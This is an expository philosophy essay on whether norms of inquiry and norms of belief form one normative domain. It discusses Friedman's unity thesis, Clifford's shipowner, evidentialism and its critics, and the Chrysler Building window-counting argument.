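# Norms of inquiry and norms of belief, and whether they form a single normative domain

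## Norms on belief, norms on inquiry and what it means to ask whether they are one domain

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, have long asked what a person ought to believe given their evidence. But people also look for evidence. They choose which questions deserve their time, how to answer them and when to stop, and they can do all of this well or badly. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, Jane Friedman (2020) argued that the norms of inquiry and the norms of belief form a single body of norms. Many other epistemologists think they form two. If Friedman is right, epistemologists will have to give up some rules about belief that nearly all of them accept, including the rule that coming to know something is never epistemically wrong.

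### Inquiry, belief and norms

Haziza's survey of the field, *Norms of Inquiry*, defines inquiry as the pursuit of an answer to a question, which may be as slight as where one's keys are. The inquirer needs an attitude directed at the question, such as curiosity or an intention to find out, and has to act on that attitude. So somebody who merely wonders whether there is beer in the fridge is not yet inquiring, and neither is somebody who opens the fridge only to exercise an arm. The action can be mental, such as doing a sum in one's head. Most inquiries also take time, which matters because the inquirer could have used that time to learn other things.

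On this definition, much of what people believe does not come from inquiry. In *The Zetetic*, Falbo gives the example of someone who is woken from a nap by a loud bang and immediately believes that there was a noise, without having looked into anything. Some philosophers use a broader notion of inquiry. Christoph Kelp, who builds his epistemology on the aim of inquiry, counts even beliefs that perception produces automatically as results of inquiry. The breadth of the notion affects how plausible it is that all norms on belief are norms of inquiry.

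A doxastic attitude is a stance on whether something is true. A traveller who wonders whether the ferry has left may believe that it has, disbelieve it, or suspend judgment. Having a belief differs from forming one. The traveller can go on believing that the ferry has left while asleep, but forming the belief happens at a particular time and can take some attention. By "judging", Friedman means just the forming of a belief. The difference between having and forming a belief matters because a norm can apply to the state, to the act of forming it, or to the whole procedure that includes that act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) points out that epistemologists assess all three.

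A norm is a standard that requires, permits or forbids something. Requirement and permission are connected. One ought to do a thing just in case one may not leave it undone, or, with O for "ought" and P for "may":

O(φ) if and only if not-P(not-φ)

A student who ought to be in class at nine may not be at the beach then, even if no rule mentions beaches, because being at the beach is a way of being absent. Friedman relies on this inference. It can turn a requirement to keep working on one question into a prohibition on forming an unrelated belief, provided that the person cannot do both at once. A permission is weaker than a requirement. Someone who may believe something need not believe it, so nobody can violate a permission.

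A simple norm on belief is that one may not believe what one's evidence clearly counts against. A traveller who sees the ferry far out on the water may not believe that it is still at the quay. A simple norm of inquiry is that if one needs to know when the next ferry leaves, one ought to read the timetable rather than guess. A traveller who never looks at the timetable and suspends judgment about the departure time has inquired badly, even though he has no belief that goes against the evidence. Friedman's list includes other norms of inquiry, which concern when to open a question, change strategy, treat a question as settled, or give up.

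Philosophers call norms of inquiry "zetetic" norms. The word comes from the Greek verb *zēteō*, "to seek or inquire", through the adjective *zētētikos*, which described a person disposed to inquire. Friedman uses it more broadly to mean "related to inquiry". Philosophical interest in inquiry is much older than the present debate. Falbo traces it to Sextus Empiricus and the Pyrrhonian sceptics, who suspended judgment on every matter and so kept every question open, and Kant still used "zeteticus" for this sort of sceptic in his lectures on logic. Friedman names Aristotle, Bacon and the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce as philosophers who counted the conduct of inquiry as part of epistemology. The nearest forerunner is Christopher Hookway, a philosopher in the pragmatist tradition. In 2006 he criticised what he called the doxastic paradigm, the assumption that epistemology's task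 is to evaluate beliefs. He thought epistemologists should ask how it is possible to be good at inquiry and treat questions about knowledge and justification as subordinate to that one. His view already contains a good part of Friedman's position.

### What a normative domain is

We can classify norms by what they govern, such as belief, inquiry, dress or driving, or by the kind of "ought" they involve. "Norm on belief" and "norm of inquiry" describe what a norm governs. If there is to be a dispute, "epistemic" has to describe the kind of "ought". If it simply meant "about belief", a norm about reading timetables would trivially not be epistemic, and Friedman would just be wrong about what the word means.

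A normative domain is a kind of "ought" together with the norms that belong to it. Gadomski (2025), in *Making Sense of Political Normativity*, describes domains as systems of evaluations, recommendations and demands, and gives the moral, the prudential (what is good for oneself), the epistemic and the aesthetic as the standard examples. A domain is different from an area of life. Gadomski observes that aesthetic norms apply most naturally to art but guide people elsewhere too. More importantly here, norms from several domains can apply to a single activity. In deciding what to inquire into, for example, one may have a moral reason not to look into a friend's diary, however curious one is, and a practical reason to have one's gums checked, however little one cares about them. Both examples come from Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*

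Normative domains often conflict without contradicting each other. Suppose a host serves oysters to a guest who knows that oysters make him ill. Etiquette requires him to eat at least one, and prudence forbids it. These verdicts are consistent because one concerns what is polite and the other what is good for him. They are consistent whether or not there is also an answer to what he ought to do all things considered. Philosophers disagree about whether there is always such an answer. Case, in *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*, treats the denial of any such overall verdict as one mark of the pluralism about "ought" that he rejects.

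Suppose, by contrast, that a single domain, etiquette, both permitted guests to leave before the guest of honour and forbade it. A guest could comply with both rules by staying, since one cannot violate a permission. But if he wanted to know whether he may politely leave, the answer would be both yes and no. Most people would conclude that one of the supposed rules is not a rule of etiquette, or that it has an unstated exception. Friedman draws the same conclusion about epistemic norms. She does not claim that every genuine domain is perfectly coherent, only that if a set of norms regularly permits and forbids the same acts, that is evidence that the set is not a genuine domain.

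One might resist even this by accepting real dilemmas, in which a single domain requires two things that nobody can do together. Some philosophers do accept them, and Haziza notes that dilemmas have a defender in epistemology too. But accepting them requires revising the logic of "ought". If one ought to do each of two incompatible things, then by the step about the beach neither is permitted, yet one would expect whatever one ought to do to be permitted. The position is respectable, but its defender has to drop one of these principles.

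A clash between a norm on belief and a norm of inquiry does not by itself settle how many domains there are. Gadomski treats normative conflicts as evidence for distinct domains. On this view, when a film director has financial reasons to take a job and artistic reasons to refuse it, the best explanation is that there are two systems of evaluation. Friedman also begins from a clash, but she has separate grounds for putting the norms in one domain, chiefly that norms of inquiry guide people towards knowledge, so she concludes that some of the norms are spurious. The choice between these two ways of reasoning depends on the independent case for keeping the norms together or apart.

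### The two halves of the unity thesis

Del Rio and Miller (2024), in *(Ir)rational Inquiry*, call Friedman's view the unity thesis and argue against it. Friedman states it as an identity between two sets. Let Z be the set of all genuine norms of inquiry and E the set of all genuine epistemic norms. The unity thesis is that Z = E, which amounts to two claims:

- Every norm of inquiry is an epistemic norm (Z ⊆ E).
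- Every epistemic norm is a norm of inquiry (E ⊆ Z).

A counterexample to either claim would refute the thesis. A critic of the claim that every norm of inquiry is epistemic needs a norm that governs inquiry but belongs to another domain. The duty to leave the friend's diary alone is a possible example but not a decisive one, because Friedman separates what the norms of inquiry require from what a person ought to do once other considerations come in, and she could count this duty among those other considerations. A critic of the claim that every epistemic norm is a norm of inquiry needs an epistemic norm that applies to people whether or not they are inquiring. The obvious candidate is the norm that one's beliefs should fit one's evidence, which seems to apply to the person woken by the bang as much as to anyone else.

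All norms of inquiry could be epistemic without all epistemic norms being norms of inquiry, and vice versa. Haziza argues that one could grant that norms of inquiry are epistemic and still accept further epistemic norms that govern belief alone. All the norms in dispute would then belong to the epistemic domain, but the unity thesis would still be false, because norms of inquiry would make up only part of that domain. So the loose claim that these norms share a domain is easier to defend than Friedman's claim that epistemic norms and norms of inquiry are the same. Conversely, one could accept only the zetetic turn, the claim that all epistemic norms are norms of inquiry. Falbo points out that this leaves room for norms of inquiry that are not epistemic, such as a moral norm to find out how a loved one is doing. She places Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen near this position, since he takes epistemic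 reasons to be a subclass of the reasons for inquiring.

One can also reject both claims, in either of two ways. Thorstad, in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, holds that the two sets of norms partly overlap. He counts a duty to gather evidence for the sake of true belief as both epistemic and zetetic, a norm against forming beliefs on matters in which one has no interest as zetetic only, and the familiar norms on belief as epistemic only. On the traditional view, the two sets do not overlap. Falbo's own position is close to this, since she takes norms of inquiry to be practical norms that happen to serve an epistemic goal. In later work, Thorstad came to deny that any norms of inquiry are epistemic.

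| Position | Is every norm of inquiry epistemic? | Is every epistemic norm a norm of inquiry? | Who defends or describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity thesis | Yes | Yes | Friedman |
| Norms of inquiry as one part of the epistemic | Yes | No | Haziza, as an option |
| Zetetic turn without the other half | No | Yes | Described by Falbo; Steglich-Petersen is close |
| Partial overlap | No, only some | No, only some | Thorstad |
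| Traditional view | No, none | No, none | Falbo, in the main |

One might also doubt that all norms on belief belong together, although the table groups them that way. In *Evaluative Epistemic Norms*, Cao proposes two sets of these norms, one that guides people in acquiring knowledge and belongs with inquiry, and another used for evaluation.

The word "genuine" matters in the definitions of Z and E because Friedman distinguishes E from CE, the epistemic norms that present-day epistemologists accept. CE is a record of epistemologists' attempts to work out what is in E, and it contains obvious inconsistencies because they disagree. CE is related to E as the contents of this year's physics textbooks are related to the laws of nature. The unity thesis is about E, so it is no objection that epistemology textbooks contain no norms about timetables, or that the norms they do contain clash with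 good inquiry. That would show only that Z differs from CE, which Friedman accepts and uses to argue that the textbooks need revising.

This makes the unity thesis harder to refute than it first appears. Whenever a critic cites a well-established norm on belief that has nothing to do with inquiry, Friedman can legitimately reply that the norm belongs to CE and not to E. But each such reply excludes another established norm from E, which makes her position less plausible, and Thorstad thinks she already has to exclude too many. On his reading, the thesis implies that a half-century of work on belief was badly wrong, and he would want an enormous amount of evidence before accepting that.

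Thorstad also divides the dispute into three questions, which is useful because people who agree on one often disagree on the next. The relationship question is how the two sets of norms are related, and the table lists the possible answers. The tension question is whether the traditional norms on belief clash with plausible norms of inquiry. The reaction question is what theorists should do if they clash. Friedman answers that the two sets are identical, that the traditional norms are inconsistent with good norms of inquiry, and that the traditional norms should probably be given up. Thorstad agrees that there is a tension but denies that it is a contradiction. He thinks an inquiry and the belief that results from it are different things to evaluate, so he would leave the norms on belief as they are. A defender of the traditional view can also accept that there is a tension and say that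 it is no more alarming than the oyster case.

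## The traditional view and the shipowner who did not inspect his ship

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner who is about to send an old ship to sea with emigrants on board. The ship was not very well built and has often needed repairs, and people have suggested to him that it may not be seaworthy. He considers an expensive overhaul but talks himself out of it, reasoning that the ship has come home from so many voyages that it will surely come home from this one. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths. He added that the owner would have been no less guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had.

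Clifford told this story under the heading "The Duty of Inquiry", but one can condemn the owner without accepting that duty. The ship's age, the repairs and the doubts are evidence he already has, and his belief goes against it. Clifford's general principle, that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence, also sounds like a norm on what to believe at a given moment. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) notes that he demanded that people gather evidence over time as well. The drownings and the insurance money make the intellectual fault even harder to isolate. The Spectator complained in January 1877 that Clifford was hardly justified in using such a man to illustrate the wickedness of credulity.

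The case needs some changes before it can test anything about inquiry. Suppose the ship has made a few safe voyages, her last captain reported nothing wrong, and nobody has voiced a doubt. The evidence is slight, but all of it suggests that she is sound, and the owner believes she is. A surveyor on the quay would have inspected her for a small fee and found rot in the hull within the hour, but the owner never asks him. Suppose also that she is laid up for the winter, so nobody's life depends on her condition. Has the owner done anything epistemically wrong?

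If the shipowner broke an epistemic norm by not inspecting his ship, then at least one norm of inquiry is epistemic and the traditional view is false. If he broke only practical or moral norms, then some norms of inquiry are not epistemic and the unity thesis is false.

### Belief on the evidence one has

Traditional epistemologists think the owner's belief is justified. Feldman and Conee's *Evidentialism* (1985) is the classic defence of this verdict. Their principle is that a person is justified at a given time in taking a doxastic attitude towards a proposition if and only if that attitude fits the evidence the person has at that time. Someone looking at a green lawn in daylight is justified in believing that there is something green in front of him. Everyone should suspend judgment about whether the number of ducks in the world is even, because nobody's evidence favours either answer.

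A report that the surveyor never wrote is not part of the owner's evidence, so it does not affect what he is justified in believing. Feldman and Conee also hold that a belief is justified if and only if it is epistemically obligatory, so on their view the owner ought to believe that his ship is sound and is not merely permitted to.

Feldman and Conee have a good reason for ignoring how people came by their evidence. Whatever the shipowner failed to do last week, he has some attitude to the ship's condition now, even if it is only suspended judgment, and rot he has not seen cannot guide his choice of attitude. His past neglect gives him no new reason to think the ship is unsound. Feldman and Conee also point out that almost nobody is fully engaged in a rational pursuit of the truth, yet everyone has some justified beliefs. They call the question of how to pursue the truth a serious epistemological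 one, but deny that their principle answers it.

Feldman was stricter in a 2000 paper that shares Clifford's title. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, he wrote that evidentialism is best seen as a theory of synchronic rationality, or what it is rational to believe at a single time. Flores and Woodard (2023), in *Epistemic norms on evidence-gathering*, quote his further claim that whether and how to gather more evidence are moral or prudential questions, not epistemic ones. This claim does not follow from evidentialism about justified belief. A theory of belief at a time could be correct even if there are other epistemic norms, so Feldman needed a separate account of what makes a duty epistemic.

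Two years later he gave one. In *Epistemological Duties*, Feldman (2002) argued that distinctively epistemological duties include only those that pertain to epistemological success. In passages reproduced in *Feldman on the Epistemic Value of Truth*, he says that someone who follows the evidence into error has achieved this success, whereas someone who reasons badly and stumbles onto a truth has not. Asking the surveyor would be an obvious means to true belief, but if success is following one's evidence, the owner has already succeeded. The survey would have given him different evidence without making him any better at following it. Much of the traditional case depends on this notion of success, and anyone who thinks that a well-informed believer is doing better epistemically than an ignorant one, when both follow their evidence perfectly, will want a broader notion.

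Brian Hedden defends a purely synchronic view of rationality in general. In a passage that Flores and Woodard quote, he denies that rationality requires anyone to seek evidence unrelated to what they care about, on the grounds that nobody has to spend the rest of their days reading Wikipedia. Stewart Cohen thinks that anyone who posits a non-practical requirement to seek further evidence has confused rationality with curiosity.

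Thomas Kelly argues that reasons for gathering evidence are instrumental, meaning that they depend on a person's goals, while what it is rational to believe once the evidence is in does not depend on them. Thorstad (2022) retells his example in *There are no epistemic norms of inquiry*. Someone at a cinema's ticket counter offers to tell a customer, free of charge, how the film ends. She would learn something true, but she may reasonably refuse because she does not want to know it. If he tells her anyway and she has reason to trust him, she has good evidence about the ending, and her wish not to know gives her no reason to disbelieve him.

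As Thorstad explains, Kelly regards theoretical rationality as a hybrid virtue that covers both belief and inquiry, so inquiry is open to rational criticism. Whether a belief is rational depends only on the evidence, while the rationality of an inquiry depends on both epistemic and practical reasons. Someone may look up tomorrow's weather both to have a true belief about it and to decide whether to take a coat. So if the shipowner had reason to care about the hull, Kelly could call him a poor inquirer and still find nothing wrong with his belief. Kelly's position is more attractive than Feldman's because it explains why neglect looks like an intellectual failing without treating it as a failure to follow the evidence. It also makes inquiry part of theoretical rationality, so Friedman's complaint that the traditional view is parochial in confining epistemology to the present moment has less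 force against it.

### Responsible inquiry and the duty to seek more evidence

Hilary Kornblith had already rejected this separation of belief from conduct in 1983. According to Feldman and Conee, he held that people are obligated to seek the truth and gather evidence responsibly, and that the justification of a belief depends on how responsibly they conducted the inquiry that led to it. He took this view partly because evaluating beliefs seems unfair if people cannot control them directly. People can control the procedures that lead to their beliefs, and Kornblith thought this made the evaluation appropriate.

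Feldman and Conee reply that involuntary beliefs can also be justified or unjustified. A person who sees that the lights are on cannot help believing it, and the belief is plainly justified. A paranoid man may be unable to stop believing that people are spying on him, and his belief is plainly unjustified, though he does not deserve blame for it. They conclude that the merits of a belief are separate from the praise or blame the believer deserves.

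Kornblith's main example is a headstrong young physicist who presents a paper to his colleagues. A senior colleague raises a devastating objection, but the physicist is so obsessed with his own success that he does not hear it, and he goes on believing his theory. Kornblith says the belief is now unjustified, although the physicist's evidence seems not to have changed.

Feldman and Conee distinguish two versions of the story. If the physicist notices that a senior colleague is objecting, that fact is evidence against his theory, and evidentialists can agree that he may no longer be justified. If he is too absorbed in admiring his own paper to notice any objection, neither his evidence nor the status of his belief changes. They grant that he may be an unpleasant fellow who lacks intellectual integrity, but they take this to be a judgment of his character. They conclude that "justified beliefs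 can result from epistemically irresponsible actions".

The reply works well for the version in which the physicist notices the objection. For the version in which he does not, Feldman and Conee mostly assert what Kornblith denies. But their verdict is more persuasive if we add a second physicist, who holds the same theory on the same evidence and misses the same objection because a fire alarm drowns it out. Neither physicist has any reason to be less confident than the other. If we advised each on how confident to be, using only what he knows, we would give them the same advice. Yet only the first has behaved badly. This suggests that Feldman and Conee are right about the belief. Whether the bad behaviour is an epistemic failing or only a defect of character is a separate question, and Kornblith may still be right about that.

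Richard Hall and Charles Johnson stated the duty to inquire in its boldest form in 1998. They said that anyone whose present evidence leaves a proposition less than certain has an epistemic duty to seek more evidence about it. Flores and Woodard report that they derived this from a more basic duty to believe truths. The shipowner has clearly violated the duty to seek more evidence, but so has nearly everybody else.

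Thorstad tests the duty on a detective who stops work each night to be with her family, though she could stay and gather more evidence about some uncertain point in her case. People say without hesitation that she ought to go home and that it is rational for her to do so. If she stayed to gather evidence when she had more reason to go home, they would call that irrational. Thorstad infers that ordinary talk about how people ought to inquire reflects all of the inquirer's reasons and not a special epistemic duty. The inference is part of his wider argument that no norms of inquiry are epistemic.

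Hall and Johnson can reply that the duty may be pro tanto, meaning that it has some weight but other considerations can outweigh it. A promise to meet a friend for lunch still has weight when one breaks it to take a child to hospital. Flores and Woodard cite Roderick Chisholm, an American epistemologist, who thought that other requirements usually override purely intellectual ones. On this reading, the detective does have an epistemic duty to stay, but her duty to her family outweighs it, so the judgment that she ought to go home is not a counterexample.

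The reply shows that the duty is not contradictory, but it leaves little reason to believe the duty exists. An outweighed duty normally still matters in some way. The person who misses lunch owes the friend an explanation, and a detective who persuaded herself against the evidence that the case was solved, so as to enjoy her evening, would have an irrational belief however pleasant the evening was. When she merely goes home, there seems to be nothing to explain or regret. The duty also applies to every uncertain proposition, so it requires everyone to investigate whether the number of ducks is even. The detective violates countless duties of this kind while she works on her case, and she would violate about as many if she were idle. Even the best inquirers break this norm all the time, and in nearly as many ways as the worst, so it cannot be the norm that the shipowner's neglect brings to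 mind.

### Criticising people who do not look

One can defend epistemic norms on gathering evidence without accepting anything so demanding. Flores and Woodard suggest that such norms may be imperfect duties, like a duty to give to charity, which people can choose when and how to fulfil. Perhaps people ought to look carefully enough into the topics they have views on. That would explain why the detective may go home, and it would require nothing of people who have no view about the ducks.

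Flores and Woodard begin with norms that most epistemologists already accept, such as the norm that one should drop a belief on getting decisive evidence against it. Dropping a belief is a change one makes, not a state one is in, so they ask why epistemic norms can govern that change but not gathering evidence. One answer is that people can always tell what evidence they have but not what evidence is out there. Flores and Woodard deny that the contrast is so sharp, since people misjudge their own feelings and degrees of confidence, and often know very well that they could check a second source. Another answer is that gathering evidence is something one does, while responding to it just happens. But weighing a lot of information can take more effort than asking somebody a question. Flores and Woodard add that Feldman and Conee themselves conceded in 2018 that no account of which evidence a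 person "has" is uniquely correct.

McWilliams (2023), in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, uses this difficulty about having evidence to argue that evidentialists are probably committed to duties to inquire. She argues that, on plausible views of what it is to have evidence, believing well sometimes requires inquiry. The shipowner might have heard a sailor mention last spring that the pumps were working hard, and not have thought of it since. If that memory is part of his evidence, he may have to search his memory to believe what his evidence supports, and that search is a small inquiry. A traditionalist could accept this but reply that it gives the owner a duty only to search his memory, not to inspect his ship.

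Even if there is no sharp line between the evidence one has and the evidence one could get, the two may still differ in important ways. Kelly's cinema-goer, for example, may refuse evidence but may not disregard it once she has it. So Flores and Woodard also need a positive argument, and they offer one based on how people criticise each other. They argue that a legitimate practice of epistemically criticising people for how they do something is a reason to think that epistemic norms govern it. There is such a practice for gathering evidence, so there is reason to think that epistemic norms govern that too.

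To show that the criticism is epistemic, Flores and Woodard draw on Antti Kauppinen and Cameron Boult, who hold that people characteristically express epistemic criticism by reducing their trust. Someone who learns that a friend never checks his facts will rely on his beliefs less, whereas someone who catches a friend lying may blame him without thinking him any worse at forming beliefs. Flores and Woodard use "legitimate" to mean that the practice has to serve epistemic goods such as reliability, which rules out distrusting women's testimony.

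Flores and Woodard give several examples. Claire gets all her nutrition news from a single website that promotes fads, and she believes its advice to put coconut oil in coffee, which happens to be good advice. Gabe announces that jobs in finance have fallen by a tenth this year because he read it in an old magazine that he assumed was current. Larry, a chemistry student, believes that electrons circle the nucleus like marbles because he looks only at the pictures in his textbook. We would trust each person less on the subject, and Flores and Woodard think this is because the person gathered evidence badly.

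An evidentialist can explain much of this without any norm on gathering evidence. The website gives Claire no good evidence for its claim. Gabe should know that waiting rooms are full of old magazines, and Larry should know that textbook pictures simplify. All three therefore seem to believe more than their evidence supports. Falbo adds that if someone like Claire had read the website and suspended judgment, criticising her would no longer seem appropriate, although she would have gathered no more evidence than Claire did. This suggests that we criticise Claire for her belief and not for failing to look further.

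Flores and Woodard reply that we can remove the clues. They think we would still criticise someone who has spent years hearing news from only a few like-minded sources, even if this person had no evidence that anything was missing. But the more clues we remove, the weaker the criticism becomes. We would rely less on this person's opinions, but we would also rely less on someone whose captors had controlled what she read, and she has not violated any norm. Flores and Woodard accept that reduced trust is criticism only if it comes with a judgment that the person is at fault, and that judgment becomes doubtful once the clues are gone. Similarly, once we know how the shipowner formed his belief, we would want a second opinion about the hull, but that does not show that he has done anything wrong.

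They take a better example for their side from Nick Hughes. Levi fears that his teammates dislike him, and without realising it he seeks out evidence that they like him and avoids evidence that they do not. Falbo's test gives a different result here. Levi's way of collecting evidence would seem faulty even if he had not yet made up his mind about his teammates, and the fault is not obviously moral or a failure to get what he wants. His bias may even make him happier. This suggests an epistemic norm on how to gather evidence, which differs from a norm requiring people to gather it. Levi looks for evidence in a biased way, whereas the shipowner does not look at all. Still, a single epistemic norm on how to gather evidence would refute the traditional view.

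It would not be enough to establish the unity thesis. Flores and Woodard themselves conclude that the two domains only partly overlap. Some norms of inquiry, such as those on taking frequent breaks, look purely practical to them. They also count the norm that beliefs should fit one's evidence as epistemic, but not as a norm of inquiry.

### Two questions about neglected evidence

Thorstad warns against inferring, from the claim that the owner's neglect makes his belief unjustified, that he had an epistemic duty to inspect the ship. Whether there is an epistemic duty to inquire (the duty question) is a separate question from whether poor inquiry can make the resulting belief unjustified (the justification question).

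On Feldman and Conee's view, the owner had no epistemic duty to inspect the ship, and his failure to inspect it cannot by itself make his belief unjustified. They can agree that inquiry affects justification by changing a person's evidence. Had the owner seen the rot, he would no longer have been justified in believing that the ship was sound. Kornblith holds that the owner did have such a duty and that failing to inspect can by itself make the belief unjustified. *Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* (2023), a University of Rochester dissertation, keeps Feldman and Conee's account of justification but adds an epistemic duty to acquire evidence. On that view, the owner should have inspected the ship, but his belief is still justified.

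The remaining combination is the one that people tend to overlook. A traditionalist can say that neglect makes the owner's belief unjustified and still deny that he had any epistemic duty to inspect. Jason Baehr and Lisa Miracchi both hold that failing to gather evidence can make beliefs unjustified, and Flores and Woodard acknowledge that such a view does not by itself yield norms on gathering evidence. A comparison with driving shows why. Nobody may drive without having passed a test, but it does not follow that everybody has to take the test, because one can comply by not driving. Similarly, a norm might forbid believing that a ship is sound without having inspected her. The owner could comply by suspending judgment. With B for "he believes that the ship is sound" and I for "he has inspected her", the norm is:

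O(not-(B and not-I))

This does not entail O(I). The norm mentions an inquiry but governs belief, so a traditionalist can accept it. It also explains Falbo's observation that the criticism no longer applies when the person suspends judgment.

However, if the owner's evidence supports the belief, then according to Feldman and Conee he epistemically ought to have it, which is O(B). O(B) and the norm about inspection together entail O(I), just as someone who has to drive for a living has to take the test. A traditionalist who wants to avoid a duty to inspect must therefore deny that people always ought to believe what their evidence supports. Some support for this denial comes from McGrath, who in *Evidentialism and Having Evidence* defends Feldman and Conee's account of justification but denies that justification is equivalent to epistemic obligation. Yet McGrath (2025), in *We have positive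 epistemic duties*, also argues that people sometimes have a duty to believe something on the evidence available to them. In any such case, a traditionalist who accepted the norm about inspection would also have to accept a duty to inspect.

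## Counting the windows of the Chrysler Building, and how the two sets of norms conflict

Friedman's argument rests mostly on a case in which a person can go wrong by learning too much, whereas the shipowner may have gone wrong by learning too little. Somebody in the window business needs to know how many windows the Chrysler Building in Manhattan has, and decides that the best way to find out is to go and count them. She stands outside Grand Central Station and has the answer after an hour of concentrated work.

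She could have learned much else in that hour from the crowds, traffic and conversations around her. She could also have used evidence she already had to work out whether she has ever jogged ten thousand miles in total, or what time it is in Shanghai. If she passed someone walking a dog on the way, she could infer that this person was not walking a peacock or a polar bear. She does almost none of this, because it would spoil the count. She believes nothing that her evidence counts against, but she succeeds only by leaving most of her evidence unused. Friedman finds this puzzling, since epistemologists normally approve of people who follow their evidence.

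Falbo describes someone who fails to concentrate. Darius, who runs a window-washing business, is counting the windows of the CN Tower. He notices that a passing child has light-up shoes, then counts a few more windows. Next he sees a smudge of pink goop and concludes that it is old gum. He keeps getting distracted in this way until he loses count. His beliefs about the shoes and the gum are reasonable. Falbo says that he is clearly a bad inquirer but appears to be a good believer.

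### The three norms

Three norms produce the conflict. With Q for a question, p for a proposition and t for a time, they are:

- Zetetic instrumental principle (ZIP): whoever wants to figure out Q ought to take the necessary means to figuring out Q.
- Evidence permission: whoever has excellent evidence for p at t may judge p at t.
- Knowledge permission: whoever is in a position to come to know p at t may come to know p at t.

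ZIP is the familiar idea that people should take the means to their ends, applied to inquiry. Friedman would accept a stronger norm that requires the best means, but the weaker one is enough for her argument. The two permissions are also weak. Most epistemologists accept that people are justified in judging what they have excellent evidence for, and that people may do what they are justified in doing. The evidence permission follows from these two claims. The knowledge permission is plausible because it is hard to see what could be epistemically wrong with coming to know something. Friedman knows of no epistemologist who explicitly denies either permission.

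Friedman restricts the case in several ways so that ZIP requires the counter to do something specific at a specific time. An instrumental norm requires people to take the means to their ends but does not specify when. Someone who would like to know the number of windows some day can watch the crowds this afternoon and count tomorrow. So Friedman considers only urgent inquiries, in which the goal is to have the answer very soon. She thinks many everyday inquiries are like this. People look for their keys because they have to leave the house, and wonder whether the neighbours are home because they need to borrow a flashlight now.

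Friedman also assumes that the counter has no competing questions. Domínguez's *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn* describes an estate agent who, five minutes before a viewing, stops checking the property for problems to look up cinema times on his phone. He wants to answer both questions, so ZIP as it stands requires him to take the means to both, but he doesn't have time. Friedman accepts that ZIP would need a qualification to deal with such cases. Leaving them out helps her argument, because with two rival questions ZIP could generate a conflict by itself, and nobody would have reason to attribute it to the norms on belief. Thorstad is less careful. His detective, Holmes, is interviewing a witness when he sees a bird flying strangely outside the window. Holmes is an amateur ornithologist and is curious about the bird, so he too has two questions.

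Finally, the counter has a good reason to want her answer. Flamini, in *On instrumental zetetic normativity*, objects that wanting to know something does not create a duty to find out. Someone who wants to know how to kill his business partner and hide her body has no duty to take the necessary means. Friedman anticipates this and stipulates that the inquirers in her cases have excellent reason to pursue their questions, so the objection affects the wording of ZIP more than the case itself. ZIP also does not account for non-zetetic considerations, so perhaps the counter should stop counting and go if the window factory calls about a welding accident.

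### Deriving the contradiction

Suppose that at time t the counter will miss her deadline unless she keeps counting, and that she could easily learn an irrelevant truth, such as that a man by the station door is carrying a cello.

1. The counter wants to know by the end of the day how many windows the building has, and counting at t is a necessary means to this.
2. So, by ZIP, she ought to count at t.
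3. She cannot both count at t and judge at t that the man is carrying a cello. For her, judging this is a way of not counting.
4. What one ought to do, one may not omit. So she may not omit counting at t.
5. So she may not judge at t that the man is carrying a cello.
6. But she has excellent evidence at t that he is carrying one. So, by the evidence permission, she may judge at t that he is.

Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other. The knowledge permission leads to the same result, since she is also in a position to come to know about the cello. Friedman thinks she could drop step 4 by restating ZIP as a prohibition on failing to take necessary means. Haziza (2023), in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, combines steps 3 to 5 into one principle, which he calls Joint Satisfiability: if someone ought to do one thing at a particular time and cannot also do another then, she may not do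 the other. Anyone who accepts that there are epistemic dilemmas will reject that principle.

Step 3 may look too strong, since one glance at a cello would hardly ruin an hour's work. Friedman agrees that the counter can take in some of the sights and still count reliably, but thinks there is a limit. An example with a deadline shows where the limit comes from. The building has 3,862 exterior windows; the other figures here are invented. Suppose the counter has exactly sixty minutes and counts 75 windows a minute. The count takes about fifty-one and a half minutes, leaving about 510 seconds. If each irrelevant judgment takes three seconds, including the time to find her place again, she can make 170 of them and still finish on time. The evidence permission allows the 171st just as it allowed the first, but ZIP forbids it because it would make her miss the deadline.

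The budget also shows that ZIP is less strict than it may seem. While the counter has time to spare, ZIP does not forbid any particular judgment, so no judgment is yet both permitted and forbidden. How often the contradiction arises therefore depends on how tight people's deadlines are. A companion paper, *Zetetic Epistemology* (Friedman 2020), argues that it arises in almost any typical inquiry. Friedman says that many of the acts the norms of inquiry forbid at a given moment will be acts of coming to know something. In her example, she telephones someone to ask what the "S.S." in ships' names stands for, and misses the answer because she is busy studying a pigeon on the bench next to her.

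The pigeon example is convincing, because watching the pigeon made her miss the answer. However, most of what people can do neither helps them answer their question nor gets in the way. Noticing that it has started to rain does not help the counter, but if it does not interfere with her counting, ZIP gives her no reason to avoid it. The conflict is common but probably not as constant as Friedman suggests.

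### Looking and judging

Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (*In Defense of Clutter*, 2022) agree that the counter ought not to let herself get distracted, but doubt that forming a belief is her mistake. Suppose she judges that more people are leaving the station than entering it. She first has to ask herself the question, look over at the entrance and attend to what she sees. All of this uses attention she needs for the windows, and forming the belief may take almost no more. If looking takes nearly all of the three seconds, then ZIP forbids the looking, the evidence permission covers only the judging, and step 3 is false.

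This is a good objection for perception, because looking and judging are separate acts, but it is weaker for inference. If the counter works out how far she has jogged in her life, she forms the belief by doing the arithmetic, and Friedman uses "judging" for the whole process of belief formation. The knowledge permission is also hard to confine to the last step of coming to know something, because it would then cover only an act that takes almost no time and leave out most of what people do to extend their knowledge.

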